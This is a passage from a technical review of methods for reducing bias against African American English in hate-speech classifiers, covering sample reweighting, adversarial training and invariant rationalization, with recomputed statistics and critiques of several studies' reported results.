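Each I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Leaving the hate class aside for now, suppose a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one harmless tweet. Without extra weights, the phrase's bias towards "offensive" is 9/10 = 0.9. An extra weight of 8 makes the harmless tweet count nine times, and the bias falls to 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. If the phrase were the only clue, a classifier trained on the unweighted tweets would give a tweet containing it a 90 percent probability of being offensive, and one trained on the weighted tweets would give it 50 percent.

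A real tweet contains many phrases. If the harmless tweet also contains "last night", making it count nine times changes the bias of "last night" too. The method therefore solves for all the weights together, by minimising

Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>c</sub>(b<sub>j</sub><sup>c</sup>) + λ‖α‖<sub>2</sub>

The first part sums each phrase's bias towards its most common class over all phrases. The second part penalises large weights. In it, ‖α‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, with λ at 0.04, the best extra weight is 5 and the bias falls only to 0.6. With λ at 0.09 or above, the best extra weight is 0. Mozafari and colleagues do not give the λ they used, so it is unclear how large their weights were.

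They then fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, except that each tweet's cross-entropy loss is multiplied by its weight:

weighted loss = −Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 + α<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>c</sub> y<sub>i,c</sub> log ŷ<sub>i,c</sub>

Here y<sub>i,c</sub> is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and ŷ<sub>i,c</sub> is the probability the model gives class *c*. For the harmless tweet in the earlier BERT example, an extra weight of 8 would raise the loss from 1.41 to 12.7 and make the tweet's gradient for every parameter nine times as large.

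### Phrases with no harmless example

The method needs at least one counterexample. If all ten tweets in the example were offensive, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal, so the bias would be 1 whatever the weights.

The shortage of harmless AAE tweets is a serious problem for reweighting in the Davidson dataset, where 98 percent of AAE tweets are labelled toxic. If a phrase appears in ten tweets, all of them in AAE, and the harmless labels are spread at random, the chance that none of the ten is labelled harmless is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82 percent. Most of the rarer AAE phrases therefore probably have no harmless tweet to upweight. Where there is one, a single crowdworker's decision may count nine times, and fine-tuning can reduce the loss by memorising that tweet without learning anything about the phrase.

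The hate class adds to the problem because the method gives extra weight to tweets from any class other than the one a phrase usually appears in, whether milder or harsher. If a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one hateful tweet, the hateful one gets the extra weight, and the classifier learns that the phrase is as likely to be hateful as offensive. By Halevy and colleagues' count, 4 percent of the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset are labelled hate and 2 percent harmless, so the counterexamples for AAE phrases are more often hateful than harmless.

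In fact-checking, the wording of a claim is never good evidence of whether it is true, and a model that can no longer predict the label from "did not" can still learn from the written evidence. A hate-speech model has to judge the words themselves. A slur is a real, if unreliable, sign of hate speech, while "finna" is no sign of it at all, but the method weakens the link between each word and the label. Some of the drop in accuracy is therefore likely to reflect a real loss in the model's ability to detect hate speech.

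The gain was modest even on the task the method was designed for. Schuster and colleagues wrote a test set of 956 pairs of claims and evidence in which no phrase predicts the label. The weights raised BERT's accuracy on this set from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on FEVER's ordinary development set from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of 7.5 and 9.8 points on the new test set for methods that train a separate model on the bias alone. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a later method that did better still.

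### Results on unlabelled tweets

Mozafari and colleagues tested their classifiers on 10,000 tweets from AAE users and 10,000 from white-aligned users in the Blodgett corpus, choosing users the same way as Davidson and colleagues (2019). The figures are average probabilities for each class, which Mozafari and colleagues treat as flag rates. The ratios come from unrounded figures.

| Class | Before: AAE | Before: white-aligned | Ratio | Gap (points) | After: AAE | After: white-aligned | Ratio | Gap (points) |
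|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.5 | 21.7 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Davidson, hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Waseem, racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.6 | 4.4 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Waseem, sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 10.7 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.6 | 14.3 |

Reweighting worked well for the offensive class. The rate for AAE users fell by almost half, and the gap between the groups fell by more than half. Part of this is general leniency, since the rate for white-aligned users also fell by a quarter. But if the AAE rate had fallen by only the same proportion, it would have been 26.7 percent, so the weights helped AAE users more than white-aligned users. The hate class also improved by either measure.

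Reweighting raised the share of AAE users' tweets flagged as sexist from 16.2 percent to 23.5 percent and widened the gap between the groups from 10.7 percentage points to 14.3. Mozafari and colleagues count this as a success because the ratio between the groups' rates fell from 2.9 to 2.6. When racism and sexism flags are added together, the gap for the Waseem classifier grew from 15.1 points to 16.4, and a Black user moderated by it would have been better off without the reweighting.

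The likely reason is that the method pulls every phrase towards equal shares of all classes, however common each class is. In Schuster and colleagues' data, which has three labels, the ten phrases most strongly associated with "refutes" ended with a weighted share of 0.30 to 0.35 for that label. An equal split suits the tweet datasets poorly because their classes are so unequal. In the Davidson dataset, 77 percent of tweets are offensive, so evening out the shares lowers the rate of that class for everyone. In the merged Waseem dataset, 68 percent are labelled "neither", so it gives extra weight to sexist tweets that contain ordinary phrases. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the fall in the offensive rate and the rise in the sexism rate for both groups. It would also explain the small rises in hate and racism for white-aligned users, though not why AAE users' rates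 for those two classes fell.

When Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it assigned white-aligned tweets to the racism class more often than AAE tweets. But BERT, fine-tuned on largely the same tweets without reweighting, assigned AAE tweets to that class at ten times the rate of white-aligned tweets. Mozafari and colleagues found that most of the AAE tweets BERT labeled racist contained words such as "n\*gga" and "b\*tch", although the racist training tweets are mostly about Muslims. They suspect that BERT learned to associate these words with race during pretraining. If so, reweighting can't remove the whole problem, because it changes only the fine-tuning data.

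The results probably look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tried four ways of attaching a classifier to BERT and reported the one where reweighting reduced bias most. The test also used unlabelled tweets, so it can't show whether the flags that disappeared were mistakes.

### Checking the reported statistics

Reweighting also lowered performance on ordinary test tweets. Mozafari and colleagues report that the F1 score fell from 81 to 78 on the Waseem dataset and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson dataset, though they probably mislabel these scores. They attribute the drop to the test tweets having the same giveaway phrases as the training tweets, which is reasonable.

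The paper describes all its F1 scores as macro F1, which counts every class equally. It also includes full tables of predictions against labels for its best classifier, a variant of BERT with an extra convolutional layer, before any reweighting. Readers can recompute the scores from these tables. In the Davidson test set, for example, 142 tweets were labeled as hate. The classifier put 75 tweets in that class, including 42 of those labeled as hate, so its F1 for hate is 2 × 42/(75 + 142) = 0.39.

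| | Waseem dataset | Davidson dataset |
|---|---|---|
| F1 by class | racism 0.66; sexism 0.90; neither 0.90 | hate 0.39; offensive 0.96; neither 0.92 |
| Macro F1, recomputed | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Weighted F1, recomputed | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| "Macro" F1 in the paper | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The published figures match weighted F1 on both datasets. The true macro F1 on the Davidson dataset is 0.75, about the same as Xia and colleagues' baseline. Of the 142 hateful tweets in the test set, the classifier labelled 42 correctly and 90 as offensive.

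The scores before and after reweighting come from plain BERT, for which the paper gives no such table. They are almost certainly weighted averages too, at least on the Davidson dataset. To reach a macro F1 of 0.91, plain BERT would need an F1 of about 0.86 on the hate class, even if it matched the stronger variant on the other two classes.

Hate speech counts for so little in weighted F1 that a classifier as good as the one in the table could stop detecting it altogether and lose only 2.2 points. The fall from 91 to 86 therefore means that the reweighted classifier got worse at the two larger classes. The fall doesn't show whether the classifier also got worse at detecting hate speech, and the paper doesn't report its score on that class.

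The significance tests have errors as well. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, and a larger result, called t, means chance is a less likely explanation. For the hate class after reweighting, the paper reports a t of 1.815 and a p-value below 0.001, but with samples this large, that t gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The t value itself looks too small. Because a probability must be between 0 and 1, its variance is limited, so the two averages and the sample size determine the smallest possible t. With averages of 4.3 and 3.1 percent and 10,000 tweets per group, that minimum is about 4.5. Four other t values in the same results are also impossibly small. For example, the t value for offensive tweets before reweighting is 17.9, but it should be at least 36.

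Either the reported t values are wrong or the samples were much smaller than 10,000 tweets. If each sample had 10,000 tweets, the remaining gap in hate predictions is statistically significant, as the paper says. If each had fewer than about 1,600, the reported t values are possible, but that gap could be due to chance. The larger gaps are statistically significant in either case. None of these tests accounts for random variation between training runs, which matters when a method depends on a few heavily weighted tweets.

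### Weights based on group and label

The Schuster weights use no information about dialect. An older and simpler method compares how many examples of each kind a dataset has with how many it would have if group and label were unrelated. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the formula, which comes from Kamiran and Calders:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

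*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that two groups and two labels produce only four different weights. The table gives these weights for the Davidson dataset, using Halevy and colleagues' count of AAE tweets and merging the hate and offensive labels into "toxic".

| Tweets | Number in the dataset | Number if dialect and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
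| AAE, harmless | about 100 | 819 | 8.2 |
| AAE, toxic | 4,778 | 4,059 | 0.85 |
| Other, harmless | 4,063 | 3,344 | 0.82 |
| Other, toxic | 15,842 | 16,561 | 1.05 |

Unlike the Schuster weights, these preserve the overall class balance. After weighting, 83 percent of tweets in each dialect group count as toxic, the same as in the whole dataset. But about 100 tweets now have the combined weight of 819, and they are no more varied than before. If ten of them aren't in AAE, that error has the weight of 82 tweets.

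Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, worked out when such weights are justified. They imagine a fair dataset, in which the label is unrelated to the group, and suppose that the real dataset is a biased selection from it. Let Q stand for probabilities in the fair dataset, P for probabilities in the real one, *y* for the label and *z* for the group. Their weight is

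w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

They set Q(y) equal to the label's share of the real dataset, which gives exactly the same weights as the older formula. Their proof that the weights recover the fair dataset rests on four assumptions:

1. The real dataset consists of examples selected from the fair one.
2. In the fair dataset, the label is unrelated to the group: Q(y | z) = Q(y).
3. An example's chance of selection depends only on its label and group, and that chance is never zero.
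4. Selection leaves the size of each group unchanged: P(z) = Q(z).

By the first assumption and Bayes' theorem, P(y | z) = Q(selected | y, z) × Q(y | z) / Q(selected | z). The second and fourth assumptions reduce this to Q(selected | y, z) × Q(y) / Q(selected). Dividing Q(y) by the result gives

w = Q(selected) / Q(selected | y, z)

If harmless AAE tweets were a tenth as likely as the average tweet to enter the dataset, each one included gets a weight of 10. Under the third assumption, these tweets are typical of the ones left out, so the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the fair dataset. The fourth assumption matters least, since Zhang and colleagues show that when the text reveals the group, a model can still learn the right relation between text and label even if the assumption fails.

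The third assumption fails for the Davidson dataset because the keyword search selected tweets by their words. It excluded AAE tweets without a Hatebase term, and reweighting the AAE tweets it included can't make them resemble the excluded ones.

The theory also assumes that every label is correct. If crowdworkers marked "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, the tweet keeps that label and gets a weight of 0.85 instead of 1. Extra weight on similarly worded, harmless AAE tweets can offset such mistakes but can't correct them.

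Zhang and colleagues tested the weights on identity terms (words that name a group, such as "gay" and "black"), not on dialect. In comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 57.4 percent of those containing "gay" are labelled toxic, compared with 9.6 percent overall. A harmless comment containing the word therefore gets a weight of 2.1, and a toxic one gets 0.17. To estimate P(y | z), they trained a simple classifier that received only the identity terms and, for two of the three datasets, the length of the text.

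They measured bias with template sentences that differ only in the group they name. FPED adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate, and FNED does the same for false negatives. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one.

| Dataset | FPED before and after | FNED before and after | AUC on the original test set |
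|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | 0.147, 0.057 | 0.204, 0.086 | 0.920, 0.897 |
| Wikipedia comments | 7.413, 4.798 | 3.673, 2.491 | 0.960, 0.956 |
| Jigsaw news comments | 3.088, 0.085 | 3.317, 2.538 | 0.928, 0.922 |

The totals for the sexist tweets, which come from Waseem's collections, are small because that dataset covers only two genders, while the other two datasets cover 50 groups. FPED fell sharply on the Jigsaw comments, mainly because the false positive rate on the templates dropped from 3.5 percent to 0.1 percent. The share of toxic templates that the classifier missed also fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.1 percent, so the classifier had not simply become more lenient. The fall in FNED was not statistically significant.

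These results are better than those of Mozafari and colleagues, with a much smaller loss in classification performance, but the problem was easier. Identity terms can be listed in advance and are either present or absent, whereas dialect is a matter of degree and a statistical model has to estimate it. The two comment datasets are also far larger, with many harmless comments for each common term. The classifiers were small neural networks without BERT's pretraining.

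### Who bears the cost

Because the weights make label and group look unrelated, they push a classifier towards flagging both groups at the same rate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated the effect when the labels are correct and one group has a higher rate of positive cases. They generated medical-style datasets of 10,000 people and repeated each simulation 3,000 times. In one version, a minority group made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5 percent of its members had a condition, compared with 10 percent of everyone else.

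Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' false negative rates, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group. That group's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the increase would not have been visible in the usual summary figures. The pattern was the same for six kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

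Like that minority group, AAE writers have a higher recorded rate of toxic tweets. The weights will make a classifier let through more AAE tweets labelled toxic. This is the intended result when crowdworkers mislabelled harmless AAE, but when a tweet really is abusive, letting it through harms its target. Ionescu and colleagues accept that reweighting may reduce bias when the labels are wrong, but their simulations don't cover that case.

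Weights can also distort how confident a classifier is. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Jigsaw news comments. He sorted them by the first identity they mentioned and by label, and gave each comment the weight

w = N / (G × n<sub>g</sub>)

where N is the number of comments, G the number of identity-and-label groups and n<sub>g</sub> the size of the comment's own group, with a ceiling of 50. Every group then has the same total weight, apart from those that reach the ceiling. He also tried Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which changes the weights during training. After each batch it multiplies the weight of a group by exp(η × the group's loss), with η at 0.001, so groups on which the model does badly count for more and more.

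The table gives results for comments that mention Black people. The ranking score is the chance that the model scores a harmless comment mentioning Black people below a toxic comment that mentions no group. Calibration error measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual share of toxic comments. The gaps compare comments that mention Black people with comments that mention no group.

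| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Gap in error rate | 16.7 points | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |
| Gap in calibration error | 8.5 points | 23.0 points | 2.7 points |
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 1.3% | 4.2% | 13.4% |

With fixed weights, the model ranks comments more fairly but makes more errors at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The test set has only 146 comments that mention Black people, so the 6-point rise in the error gap amounts to about nine comments. The change in calibration is larger and clearer. Group DRO narrows the calibration gap mostly by making the probabilities unreliable for all comments.

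Under fixed weights, the average toxicity score for harmless comments that mention white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5 percent to 10.4 percent. A platform that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.9 would delete about twenty times as many of these harmless comments as before. The cause may be very large weights on a few rare comments, although Surana didn't test smaller weights.

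These results are for comments *about* a group, which anyone may have written, so the figures for Black people don't directly measure what happens to posts *by* Black writers. The risk of confident mistakes probably applies to those posts too, because harmless AAE tweets are rare enough in both main datasets that they would also need large weights.

### Dropping and repeating tweets

Researchers can also drop half the tweets of a given kind instead of halving the weight of each one. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried removing tweets from the Founta dataset before training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They counted a tweet as AAE if its AAE score was higher than its white-aligned score, a looser rule than the usual cut-off. In one training set, they removed white-aligned tweets until both dialects had the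 same number of tweets. In another, they also gave both dialects the same mix of labels.

Matching the labels did little for fairness. From the first training set to the second, the false positive rate for the abusive class rose from 8.9 to 10.7 percent for AAE tweets and from 4.5 to 4.9 percent for white-aligned tweets. In the hateful class, the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.5 percent for AAE tweets and rose from 0.8 to 2.3 percent for white-aligned tweets, which reversed the gap. Iftimie and Zinn conclude that the disparities stayed about the same. Their method only removed white-aligned tweets, so it added no harmless AAE. Overall accuracy fell from 80.1 to 77.7 percent, perhaps partly because the training set was smaller.

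*Differential Tweetment* (2021) tested preferential sampling, which drops some examples and repeats others, on classifiers biased against AAE. Accuracy changed little and bias fell in many cases, but the effects varied widely between datasets. This variation would be expected if the result depends on which few harmless AAE tweets a dataset happens to contain.

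## Training the model to ignore dialect

Reweighting makes dialect a weaker clue to the label, but a classifier can still use it. Adversarial training is meant to remove the clue from the vectors the classifier uses. If AAE tweets and other tweets had indistinguishable vectors, the predictions couldn't depend on dialect, however skewed the labels were.

Xia and colleagues tried this on the Davidson and Founta datasets. Their encoder was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Others have since applied the method to the pretrained model BERT and its successors.

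### Encoder, classifier and adversary

The model's encoder H turns each tweet x into a vector. A classifier C predicts the tweet's toxicity label y from that vector, and an adversary D predicts the tweet's dialect z from the same vector. The dialect labels come from the Blodgett dialect model.

In the first phase, Xia and colleagues train only the encoder and the classifier, in the ordinary way:

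min<sub>C,H</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(C(H(x<sub>i</sub>)), y<sub>i</sub>)

L is the cross-entropy loss. By the end of this phase the vectors contain whatever helps to predict the label, including dialect.

The second phase alternates between two steps. With the encoder fixed, the adversary learns to recognise AAE:

min<sub>D</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> L(D(H(x<sub>i</sub>)), z<sub>i</sub>)

Then the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier train on a combined loss:

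min<sub>H,C</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [α × L(C(H(x<sub>i</sub>)), y<sub>i</sub>) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x<sub>i</sub>)), 0.5)]

The 0.5 replaces the true dialect label, so this part of the loss is lowest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50 percent probability of being AAE, which is a pure guess. Each step takes two passes through the training data, and the researchers repeat the pair of steps ten times.

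The weight α balances predicting the label against hiding dialect. Xia and colleagues set it at 0.05, which gives hiding dialect nineteen times as much weight. If the adversary assigns a 90 percent probability to a tweet being AAE, its part of the loss is 1.20, compared with 0.69 at 50 percent. Fully hiding this tweet's dialect therefore lowers the combined loss by 0.95 × 0.51, or 0.49, while cutting the toxicity prediction's loss from 1.41 to 0.41 lowers it by only 0.05. The imbalance is limited, because the adversary's part can't fall below 0.69. Once it gets there, only better toxicity predictions can reduce the loss further.

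With a large α, the model overfitted and its accuracy on validation tweets (those held back for tuning) dropped sharply. With α near zero, accuracy fell even on the training tweets. This is unsurprising, since an encoder that gives every tweet the same vector hides dialect completely but also removes the information needed for any other task.

### Results on the Founta and Davidson datasets

The table compares the adversarial model with a similar network trained without an adversary. All figures are percentages. The Blodgett rows use the 20,000 AAE tweets that Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless.

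| Measure | Founta, baseline | Founta, adversarial | Davidson, baseline | Davidson, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.18 | 80.27 | 91.90 | 90.68 |
| Macro F1 | 66.15 | 66.80 | 75.15 | 76.05 |
| FPR for offensive, AAE test tweets | 20.94 | 17.69 | 38.27 | 42.59 |
| FPR for hate, AAE test tweets | 3.23 | 2.60 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| FPR for offensive, Blodgett tweets | 16.44 | 14.29 | 23.68 | 24.34 |
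| FPR for hate, Blodgett tweets | 5.03 | 4.52 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The method had modest success on the Founta dataset. The false positive rate for the "offensive" label on AAE tweets fell by about a sixth, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. One tweet that the model stopped flagging begins "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh". But Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE, so it is unclear whether the gap between dialects narrowed or the model became less likely to flag tweets in any dialect.

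On the Davidson dataset, every false positive rate went up. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which had only 49 AAE tweets labelled harmless, too few to show an improvement. The published rates were probably calculated on more tweets, since neither 38.27 nor 42.59 percent of 49 is a whole number. Both rates fit a total of 162 (62 and 69 tweets), so the "non-offensive" count seems to include tweets labelled hate. With either total, the rise amounts to about seven tweets at most.

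A small test set can't explain the Blodgett rows, though, because they cover 20,000 AAE tweets and the model did slightly worse on them. A likelier cause is the shortage of harmless AAE in the training data, since training the model to ignore dialect doesn't add any harmless examples.

### Adversarial training with BERT and RoBERTa

Okpala, Cheng and colleagues, in *AAEBERT*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on eight datasets. They used BERT itself, BERTweet (pretrained on tweets) and HateBERT (BERT with further pretraining on Reddit communities banned for hateful or offensive posts). They replaced the two phases with a single loss:

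L = L<sub>C</sub> − αL<sub>A</sub>

L<sub>C</sub> is the classifier's loss and L<sub>A</sub> is the adversary's. The minus sign means the adversary's mistakes lower the total loss. The weight on the adversary's loss is α, which Okpala and colleagues set to 1.

AAEBERT, a fourth model, is BERT trained for nine more days on 1.29 million tweets by AAE users. It labels the dialect of each training tweet and produces a vector for the tweet, which goes to the adversary along with the classifier's vector. This design is odd because the adversary can detect the dialect from AAEBERT's vector even if the classifier's vector doesn't reveal it.

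To measure bias, Okpala and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities over 999 tweets by AAE users and 999 by white-aligned users.

| Model and class | Before: AAE | Before: white-aligned | Ratio | After: AAE | After: white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson offensive | 35.7% | 13.9% | 2.6 | 49.8% | 31.6% | 1.6 |
| BERTweet, Davidson offensive | 47.6% | 17.9% | 2.7 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 1.1 |
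| BERT, Founta abusive | 25.7% | 12.5% | 2.1 | 23.5% | 15.4% | 1.5 |
| BERTweet, Founta abusive | 30.2% | 14.8% | 2.0 | 21.5% | 19.9% | 1.1 |
| BERT, Founta hateful | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.1 | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| BERTweet, Founta hateful | 9.6% | 3.8% | 2.5 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 1.0 |

All the ratios moved towards 1, and Okpala and colleagues conclude that the method is effective. But the figures for white-aligned users rose in every row, and the figures for AAE users also rose on the Davidson dataset.

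A worse problem is that the debiased model treats the two groups equally mainly because it barely distinguishes between tweets. The t statistics in the paper show how much the probabilities varied from tweet to tweet. For BERTweet's offensive class, the standard deviation was about 38 percentage points before debiasing and about 6 afterwards. The debiased model therefore gave nearly every tweet, from either group, a probability of roughly 70 percent. That is close to what a model would predict if it ignored the text, since 77 percent of the Davidson dataset is labelled offensive. A platform that acted on the most likely class would flag almost every tweet.

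Plain BERT kept more of its variation on the Davidson dataset, and its ratio improved less. Okpala and colleagues publish no F1 scores for the debiased models, but they report that performance dropped once α reached 0.5 and that bias began to improve only at 0.8 and above.

Iftimie and Zinn kept closer to Xia and colleagues' procedure, with the same α of 0.05, but used RoBERTa and the Founta dataset. When their training set had equal numbers of tweets per dialect, adversarial training lowered the false positive rate for the abusive class on AAE tweets only from 8.9 to 8.7 percent. When they also gave both dialects the same mix of labels, it lowered this rate from 10.7 to 8.6 percent. However, the rate for the hateful class rose from 1.5 to 4.4 percent on AAE tweets and from 2.3 to 5.8 percent on white-aligned ones, so a platform that removes only hate speech would have wrongly deleted more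 tweets from both groups.

They also tried a single combined loss like the one Okpala and colleagues used, with similar results. So the gain that Xia and colleagues saw on the Founta dataset with an LSTM has not clearly carried over to pretrained models.

### Why dialect information survives

Even in Xia and colleagues' own experiments, the adversary could still recognise AAE fairly well. Its accuracy fell by about 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. When they trained for longer to remove more of the dialect information, the toxicity classifier's accuracy collapsed after six passes on the Davidson dataset and eight on the Founta dataset. Adding more adversaries hid more of the dialect but didn't reliably lower the false positive rate.

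Part of the reason is that the two halves of the combined loss conflict. If a tweet's vector contained no information about dialect, the classifier would have to flag both dialects at the same rate, because its only input is the vector. Flagging them at the same rate would contradict many of the labels.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that dialect information survived adversarial training even when dialect and label were uncorrelated and the adversary could no longer detect dialect. They took 166,000 tweets from the Blodgett corpus, half in African American English and half in Standard American English, with the same mix of labels in each half. They trained an LSTM to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, while an adversary tried to predict the dialect. The adversary ended at 49.0 percent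 accuracy, no better than chance.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new dialect classifier, or probe, on its vectors. The probe had the same design as the adversary, but it reached 56.0 percent accuracy, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the training. Without adversarial training, a probe reached 64.5 percent. On a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.1 percent.

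This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current state. The vectors keep changing, so the adversary is never trained on a fixed set, as a probe is. Elazar and Goldberg also examined the tweets whose dialect could still be predicted in at least nine out of ten repeated runs. These contained rarer words than other tweets, and the encoder has few chances to learn to disguise a word that appears only a few times in training. Sentence structure also revealed dialect, as in "Going over Bae house", where SAE would have "Bae's".

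Making the adversary larger or weighting it more heavily did not consistently help. Using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8 percent on the emoji task, but with ten the model could no longer learn the task. Leakage was also higher in a skewed version of the data, where each emoji class came mostly from one dialect. A probe still reached 60.6 percent accuracy on that version after adversarial training. Hate-speech datasets resemble the skewed version more than the balanced one.

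*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, disputes how much this matters. The researchers repeated the experiments on the mention task and found that the probe did poorly on new samples and on text from other sources, so it had probably learned quirks of one dataset. The objection applies less to the emoji result, which held up on 166,000 new tweets, though 59.7 percent is still a weak signal.

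Dialect is much easier to recover from fine-tuned BERT. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a probe identified the dialect of Founta tweets with 93.0 percent accuracy, averaged over the two dialects so that guessing scores 50 percent. After adversarial fine-tuning with five adversaries, the probe's accuracy was still 84.5 percent. Accuracy on the hate-speech task hardly changed, from 82.0 to 81.9 percent.

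Hauzenberger and colleagues got better results by training only adapters, small extra modules inserted into a BERT model whose own parameters stay frozen. The probe's score fell from 82.1 to 65.6 percent, while accuracy on the task fell from 80.9 to 80.5 percent. But they measured only how well a probe could detect the dialect, and didn't check whether the model flagged fewer harmless AAE tweets.

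Lowering a dialect classifier's accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce false positives. In most of Iftimie and Zinn's tests, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83 percent to below 35 percent, but false positive rates barely changed. The low accuracy also doesn't prove that the model had lost the dialect information. Only about a fifth of the test tweets count as African American English (AAE), so a classifier that always answered "AAE" would score about 20 percent. A classifier that systematically confused the dialects would also score badly, but anyone could recover the dialect by reversing its answers.

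### Invariant rationalization

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and restricts which words the classifier receives. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, used three networks built on RoBERTa. A generator selects some of the words in a tweet and masks the rest. One predictor guesses the toxicity label from the selected words alone, with loss L<sub>i</sub>. A second predictor receives the same words plus the tweet's dialect, with loss L<sub>e</sub>. The generator minimises

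L<sub>i</sub> + L<sub>reg</sub> + λ × max(0, L<sub>i</sub> − L<sub>e</sub>)

L<sub>reg</sub> keeps the selection short and the selected words close together. The last term addresses bias. Suppose the first predictor, which is given only the selected words, has a loss of 0.5, and the second, which is also given the dialect, has a loss of 0.3. The words' relationship to the label must then differ between dialects, and the generator incurs a penalty of 0.2λ. It can avoid the penalty by selecting words that indicate the same label in every dialect. After training, only the generator and the first predictor are needed, so the system can classify a new tweet without being given its dialect.

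Chuang and colleagues trained the model on a version of the Founta dataset with 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | F1, all tweets | F1, AAE tweets | FPR, AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 91.7 | 95.9 | 16.9% |
| Deleting listed words | 90.9 | 95.1 | 18.7% |
| Rationalization by word type | 91.0 | 95.0 | 19.6% |
| Rationalization by dialect | 91.0 | 93.1 | 14.0% |

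The second row is a baseline that deletes every word on a list of slurs, swear words and identity terms before training and testing. It raised the false positive rate for AAE, presumably because RoBERTa used other words associated with the dialect. The third row uses the kind of listed word in a tweet instead of the tweet's dialect, and it also made results for AAE worse. Only the version that used dialect labels in training helped, and its gain of about 3 points is close to what Xia and colleagues got on the Founta dataset.

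Chuang and colleagues tested the version of the debiased model that had the lowest false positive rate among those with a good enough F1. They describe this rule only for the debiased models, so some of the improvement may come from the selection rather than the debiasing. The loss in F1 was four times as large on AAE tweets as overall, though, as before, the labels can't show how much of that loss is real.

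The examples in the paper suggest that the generator can also remove evidence of abuse. In one harmless tweet, it dropped a swear word and kept "blame", and the classifier correctly classified the tweet as harmless. In another, the writer talks of beating up an ex. The generator kept "beat" but masked the insult that followed, and the classifier classified that tweet as harmless too.

### Dialect-blind and dialect-aware classifiers

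Elazar and Goldberg call the aim of adversarial training "fairness by blindness". The main objection is that dialect can affect what a post means. A classifier completely blind to dialect has to treat a greeting with "n\*gga" between Black friends the same as those words from a hostile stranger. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) argue from cases like this that a model should learn more about dialect.

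In one study, researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 45,000 online posts that annotators had labelled for offensiveness and four other properties, including whether the author belonged to the group the post was about. They also trained some versions to recognise African American English (AAE) as a side task. The aim was for the shared encoder to learn which features belong to the dialect and stop treating them as signs of offence.

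| Training | FPR for offensive, AAE | FPR for offensive, other posts | F1 for author's group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property at a time | 37.2% | 19.0% | 0.000 |
| One property, plus dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 0.108 |
| All five properties | 33.1% | 18.1% | 0.235 |
| All five, plus dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 0.227 |

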